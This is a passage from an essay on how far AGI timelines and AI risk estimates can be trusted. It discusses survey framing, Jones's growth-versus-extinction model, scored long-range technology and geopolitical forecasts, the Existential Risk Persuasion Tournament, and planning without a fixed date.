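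The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, the mean was 9% for the broader question about "extremely bad" effects of HLMI and 16.2% for the direct question about extinction. The broader question should have produced the higher figure, because extinction is one of those effects. One likely reason it didn't is that respondents had to divide 100% among five options. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar criticism that the survey's framing shapes the answers. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. Even sound sampling, though, would not remove the gap between the two answers.

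Researchers can also assign a sizeable probability to a risk they don't think about much. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and according to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

A probability can still be useful when it isn't based on an observed frequency. Someone deciding whether to support a treaty has to act on some view of the risk, and people who refuse to give a number usually act as if the risk were zero. Many AI researchers surveyed do not think the risk is close to zero, but the surveys cannot establish whether 2% or 20% is more accurate.

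### The risk that growth forecasts leave out

Most economic projections leave out catastrophe, loss of control and a deliberate halt. O'Neill and colleagues plotted five paths for world GDP per head to 2050, each based on a different study. Output grows in four of them, and in the fifth humanity goes extinct. Ruan finds a similar split in economic theory between models of growth under AGI and models of the trade-off between growth and risk. Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model is in the second group, conclude that gradual adoption can be best for society when the harms are uncertain.

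A model that leaves out catastrophe assumes in effect that people will prevent it. Sytsma is unusual in stating this assumption openly in the RAND simulations, and Erdil and Besiroglu include AI that does not do what people want among their objections to explosive growth. The long-run projections by Arnon, the OECD and Goldman Sachs have no term for a disaster caused by AI. This omission matters little when a projection covers only modest tools, but it matters a great deal when the AI is powerful enough to raise growth to 30%.

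Multiplying forecast output by the chance of survival does not adequately account for the risk of catastrophe. Growth of 30% a year from 2055 would make the economy 190 times as large by 2075. With a 10% chance of losing everything, expected output would still be 171 times its 2055 level. The two cases would look almost the same on a chart of expected output, but few people would be indifferent between them. Comparing them properly requires estimating how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already well off.

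### Jones's model of growth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might end humanity. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a risk δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has multiplied by e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The society should continue as long as

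δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, in multiples of what a person consumes in a year. For Americans today it is about six, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. Jones sets g at 10% and δ at 1%. The society should then stop when v reaches ten.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from another dollar. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones measures with γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Consumption then has to grow about 55-fold for v to reach ten. When γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and v is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has grown by only 57%.

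| Curvature (γ) | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

Economists commonly use all of these values of γ, yet the acceptable risk ranges from one in three to one in fifty across them. The result is just as sensitive to δ, the yearly risk. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the society should stop using the AI when v reaches five. Because v is already six, the society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

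With γ at 2, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even a society offered unlimited consumption should therefore accept a risk p only if (1 − p) × 7 is at least 6, which limits p to one in seven, or about 14%. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median answer of 10% is below that limit and the mean of 18.3% is above it, so people who agree on the value of wealth could still reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two they use.

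People might accept a larger risk from AI if it also lengthened their lives. Jones points out that an AI that cured diseases would offer gains "in the same units" as the risk, years of life, and these do not lose value the way extra consumption does. For example, if AI doubled everyone's remaining years at today's standard of living, a person who cared only about their expected years of life would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, which makes the gamble worse, but Jones finds that lower mortality can make large risks acceptable even to a society that cares a great deal about the future.

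Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off. His simple model also treats all the growth and danger as if they happened at once, so it cannot measure the value of waiting until research has made AI safer, which is the main argument for a slowdown. The model still implies that this value could be very large, because when γ is 1, cutting the yearly risk from 2% to 1% changes the best choice from not using AI to using it for 40 years.

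The blogger harsimony calls another assumption, that society can decide collectively about AI, "a big if". People with different incomes would disagree about whether to use it. With γ at 1 and a yearly risk of 2%, anyone who consumes less than about 37% of the American average, or roughly $15,000 a year, should want to use the AI even though the average American should not. Poorer countries could therefore see an agreement not to use the AI as a decision to keep them poor, even if rich countries thought it obviously sensible.

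## How far forecasts over 25 to 50 years can be trusted

A forecast made in 2026 for 2075 covers 49 years, and hardly anyone has checked forecasts that long. In 2014 the press praised predictions that Isaac Asimov had made 50 years earlier, but nobody seems to have scored the full list. The longest systematic records cover 25 to 33 years, and few of the forecasts in them resemble a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

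### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on them when making grants. He found a few studies, commissioned another, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but none could hold a sensible conversation, so a judge could mark the forecast right or wrong. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is much easier to check (the actual figure was about 6.1 billion).

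Most forecasters also left out how confident they were. Getting half of their predictions right is a good result if they were 50% sure of each, but a poor one if they were 90% sure. Forecasters can also score well by choosing easy questions, so a fair test needs a simple baseline. AGI surveys improve on most of the older exercises by asking for probabilities, but they rarely include a baseline. Davidson's calculation, based on the decades without AGI, could serve as one.

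### Scored forecasts of technology

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts' accuracy. A forecast counted as true if, anywhere in the world, a prototype had passed its tests, a company was selling the product or an army was using it. The judges could also give partial credit.

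Kott and Perconti compared their result with studies by Albright, by Parente and Anderson-Parente, and by Fye and colleagues:

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology in 2020 | 20 to 29 | 76%, with partial credit |
| Albright | Technology in 2000 | 33 | About 80% for computers and communication, under 50% for other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care | 30 | 72% |
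| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with a date | 11 or more | 14% |

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap between 14% and the other results. Kott and Perconti's study counted a technology that arrived ten years early as a success. Fye and colleagues required it to arrive within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. Under that rule, the 2023 survey's HLMI date of 2047 would be a success only if HLMI arrived between about 2040 and 2054. Forecasts of AGI usually give a date, so the 14% is the more relevant warning, though a forecaster who gives a wide range of years claims less than one who names a single year.

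The 72% is also less impressive than it looks. The forecasters said that nine of the 18 developments would happen and nine would not, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20.

Computing has been easier to predict than most technology. In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The forecasts Albright assessed came from the 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) describes it as one of the most famous and respected works of its kind. Albright suggested that the computing forecasts did well because the cost and power of computers were already following steady trends in 1967. AI has similar trends today, which is a reason to take projections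 of computing power seriously, but nobody knows how far along those trends AGI lies. The results for physical technology also suggest more caution about dates for robots than for software.

Kott and Perconti removed the original forecasters' caveats, changing "possible if research succeeds" to "will be available", so their score does not measure whether those forecasters were too confident. They also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict. That omission matters a great deal for AI, because someone who puts AGI after 2050 could be failing to predict its earlier arrival.

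### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The most careful test of 25-year forecasts comes from politics. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also made forecasts about 40 possible border changes and secessions.

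Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(f − x)²

where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives averages over all three periods. Its last column is the approximate score of someone who knew how often change would happen overall and gave that figure every time.

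| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Both groups therefore knew something useful about the next 25 years. Specialists did clearly better than the other group on nuclear weapons but no better on borders, where errors grew with the length of the forecast about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

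*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, expresses the nuclear result as a ranking. In pairs of one country that became a declared nuclear power within 25 years and one that did not, specialists gave the higher probability to the first 97% of the time, and the other forecasters did so 89% of the time. The follow-up also suggests that the questions may have been easy. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and Pakistan and North Korea were already known to be working on weapons.

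Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. The samples were small (four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were specialists), people answered quickly, and the scale had no options between 0 and 10%, so 65% of answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters "a sporting chance".

AGI lacks most of what made the spread of nuclear weapons manageable to forecast. Forecasters could compare countries with one another and with countries that already had nuclear weapons, whereas AGI has no precedent and AI changes quickly. The result on borders is probably the better guide to AGI forecasts, so knowing a lot about AI may not make someone good at predicting when AGI will arrive.

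One of the study's ideas does carry over directly. Tetlock and colleagues expected many people to misjudge how risk builds up over time. If an event has chance f each year, the chance that it happens within T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

so a yearly chance of 1% comes to 63% over a century, and neither 1% nor 100%. AI researchers seem to handle this well as a group. In 2023, those asked about fixed years gave HLMI a median chance of 30% within 20 years. At a constant yearly risk, that implies 1 − 0.7², or 51%, within 40 years, and their median answer was 50%. Their answers are consistent with each other, but so are those of someone who has no idea whether AI is speeding up or slowing down.

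### The record of predictions about AI

Forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record so far. In Michie's poll of the early 1970s, the 17% who expected it within 20 years were wrong, while the quarter who expected it to take more than 50 years have not yet been proved wrong. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. It had not arrived by then, but that forecast implied a 90% chance that it wouldn't.

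In a study cited by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. They found that the experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". This is good evidence against deferring to a single expert who names a year.

A new prediction can be true even if it resembles ones that failed. Suppose people in every decade say that AI is about 20 years away, as critics have long suspected they do. All of these predictions fail except those made about 20 years before AI arrives. The pattern shows that such a prediction carries little information about when AI will arrive, but it does not show that AI is still far off.

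A collection of published predictions probably also contains too many early dates, because someone who expects AI in 20 years usually has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 200. Surveys reduce this problem by asking everyone on a list.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute designed the process to reward accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast more accurately. Forecasting stopped on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT launched.

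These median answers come from a summary of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The question on AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that it existed.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| World output grows more than 15% in some year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |

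After four months of debate, the superforecasters and the experts still gave very different forecasts for 2050. However, few people answered these questions. The figures in the AGI rows come from about 30 superforecasters, 12 to 15 experts and only five AI specialists.

The superforecasters thought AGI was likely this century but growth above 15% a year was extremely unlikely. If growth that fast requires AGI, their medians imply only about a 4% chance that it would follow AGI. Davidson put the chance that explosive growth would follow sufficiently advanced AI at more than one in three, even though his threshold was 30% a year, twice as high. The superforecasters' skill did not bring their views any closer to those of the economists and analysts who expect explosive growth.

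A survey after the tournament produced a stranger result. It asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as growth above 15% in some year. It also asked for the chance of growth above 15% by 2100, without the label. The later date allows 30 more years, so its probability cannot be lower. Yet it was lower in every group:

- superforecasters: 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100
- all experts: 16% and 10%
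- AI specialists: 15% and 5%

If the same people answered both questions, these medians show that some of them gave inconsistent answers. Those respondents must have reacted to the label or answered without comparing the two questions. If wording alone can change a probability threefold, the difference between a 10% and a 15% chance of very fast growth means little.

### Accuracy over one year and over thirty

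Shorter-term forecasts can at least be scored. Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with the results and found that people had badly underestimated AI revenue. The respondents came mostly through a newsletter and social media.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
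| Cybench, computer security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and worse on questions about other developments. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three levels rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time, although three questions are too few to prove much.

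Other experts have been too cautious about benchmarks. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

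These scores are weak evidence about who is right on AGI. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. The two groups could agree on next year's benchmark scores because they disagreed about other things. Ege Erdil, for example, distrusts benchmarks as a measure of how much progress AGI still requires, so another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not refute him.

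Small errors in a growth rate also compound. If one forecaster expects a quantity to triple each year and another expects it to grow by a factor of 2.5, their forecasts differ by 20% after one year and by a factor of about 240 after 30 years. Both might look accurate for several years, especially if the measurements are noisy.

A long forecast also depends on events that matter little to a short one. Someone who expects current trends to continue and someone who expects investment to collapse in 2031 should give nearly the same forecast for 2027. A superforecaster's record is limited evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead. Muehlhauser points out that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made the term famous, ran for only one to six months.

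### What follows from a moving median

The median HLMI date in the AI Impacts surveys moved from 2060 to 2042 between 2022 and December 2024. This looks like evidence of poor forecasting, because people who expect to change their minds in a known direction should do it at once. Let p be today's probability that AGI arrives by 2050, and p′ the probability that the same person will give next year. For a rational forecaster,

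p = E[p′]

where E is the average over everything the person might learn in between. The probability can jump a long way, but nobody should be able to tell in advance which way it will go.

The rule holds for the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year, but only loosely for a median arrival date. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, each year without it would move the median one year later. A sensible forecaster's median might therefore move slightly later in most years and occasionally move much earlier.

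One large jump in a forecast is compatible with good calibration. Suppose that researchers gave HLMI a 30% chance by 2042 when asked in 2022, and a 50% chance when asked in 2024. If they are well calibrated, HLMI arrives by 2042 in 30% of all possible futures, and in half of the futures in which the forecast rises to 50%. As many as 60% of futures could therefore include such a rise, since half of 60% is 30%. The median has also moved earlier in all three intervals between the surveys, but this is not decisive evidence of poor calibration, because it would happen one time in eight in a series with no bias.

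A charitable explanation for the move to earlier dates is that researchers were slow to learn from the evidence. AI became able to do things that many of them had doubted it would do soon, and they were right to respond. But the technology behind ChatGPT already existed when they answered in 2022, so their dates then were probably too late for the evidence available. If they still learn slowly, 2042 may be too late as well. An outsider who believes this has a reason to choose an earlier date, even though the researchers could not consistently give one date while expecting to move it.

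The forecast dates may instead reflect excitement about recent news. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved much further than the dates for specific tasks. If excitement caused most of that shift, a disappointing year could move the median later again, and a forecast of 2042 would deserve little more trust than the forecast of 2060 did.

Forecasters also copy one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were independent. In Hadshar's summary of the tournament, teams justified early dates by citing Cotra's revision, recent moves on Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey. One team suggested deferring to people who had thought about the subject for longer. Sarma and colleagues say that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and computing models all show it, but a forecast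 that draws on three others adds little evidence by agreeing with them.

Late learning explains the direction of the move better than mood does, since AI did improve and forecasters who expected rapid progress on benchmarks were often right. Forecasts for specific tasks changed little, however, which suggests that mood accounts for part of the move's size. When the same people are questioned repeatedly, their answers also shift less in a single direction. Among LEAP members asked twice within nine months how much AI would matter by 2040, 74% stayed within one point on the ten-point scale, 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more than that. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and his group moved its dates earlier again in 2026. People who respond to evidence as it arrives would be expected to change their forecasts in both directions.

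### One event and many ways to judge it

A forecaster is well calibrated if things they give a 20% chance happen about one time in five. AGI will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can test calibration on its arrival alone. Whether it arrives by a given date could still be evidence for one forecaster over another, though it wouldn't show that either one's probability was right. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and another gives it 15%. If it arrives by then, the odds that the first had the better view rise fourfold. If it doesn't, they fall by roughly half.

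Tetlock and colleagues checked how much their results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts against hypothetical outcomes. The lead held by specialists on nuclear weapons would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Luck can also affect the scores of AGI forecasts, which have far fewer questions to average over.

People may not agree on when AGI has arrived, and some of the AI researchers in the Cybernews poll think it already has. The tournament relied on Bostrom's verdict and LEAP on a vote, so forecasters in both had to predict the judges' standards as well as the technology.

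Forecasters have little to gain from being right about 2075. Few of the people who answer surveys now will still be working then, and the institutes that ran the surveys may no longer exist. Muehlhauser lists weak incentives among the faults of past forecasting exercises and notes that, as far as he could tell, the teams behind even the best-known ones never checked whether their forecasts were right. People with strong views about AI are also more likely to answer surveys about it.

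Forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, and manufacturers then planned around it because none of them wanted to fall behind. A widely believed forecast of AGI by 2035 could attract enough investment to bring AGI forward, or alarm governments enough to delay it. If governments delayed AGI until 2050, the forecast would look wrong even if AGI would have arrived by 2035 had nobody made the forecast.

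Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND rates specific dates and forecasts of economic impact as the least robust signals, and trends in computing power and investment as among the most robust. These ratings are judgements of how consistent and independent each signal is, and are not based on a scored track record. The review also calls for some caution because GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of its text, even though Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

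### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts the way defence planners use the possibility of a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. Policymakers could start with measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as training officials who understand AI and building the capacity to test new systems. This approach is harder to apply to measures with serious drawbacks. For example, strict rules written for AGI in 2030 could hold back useful products for 20 years if it arrived in 2050.

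Many decisions don't need a precise median date for AGI. A pension fund with payments due in 2070 would make much the same plans whether the median were 2042 or 2057, because either date leaves a serious chance that AGI arrives long before the payments are due and a serious chance that it doesn't. Forecasts give the fund reason to plan for both possibilities, but they can't support a plan that works only if AGI arrives between 2050 and 2060.

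Governments would benefit more from conditional forecasts, which would give the chance of AGI by 2050 both with and without a proposed law. An official who hears only that the chance is 40% doesn't learn how the law would change it. However, only one of the two forecasts could be checked against what happened, because the law would either pass or not.

The best way to test long-range views sooner is to find questions on which people with early and late dates disagree now. METR's 80% time horizon provides one. The median LEAP expert expects it to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Starting from 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, it has to double about 1.4 times:

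- At 4 to 7 months per doubling, it reaches eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027.
- To take until mid-2030, each doubling would need about three years.

If METR measured eight hours in early 2027, the experts' median would have been about three years too late, on a question that was only months old when they answered it. That would be a reason to suspect that the same experts' date for AGI is also too late. However, one early result would not prove their median wrong, and METR would need more long tasks to measure eight hours reliably.

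The persuasion tournament also asked when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old video game in at most 100 hours of play. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and a 5% chance before 2035. The experts' median was 2046, with a 5% chance before 2029. If such a system appeared by 2030, superforecasters would have made a serious error about AI over eight years. A forecast over that period tests long-range judgement much better than a forecast of next year's benchmark scores.

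Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools of thought choose such questions together and agree beforehand how far each result should change their minds. People who expect AGI in the 2030s and people who expect it after 2050 could each name results that they think likely by 2030 but the other side does not. The results would have to cover benchmarks as well as paid work and physical tasks, where the two sides' forecasts differ most.
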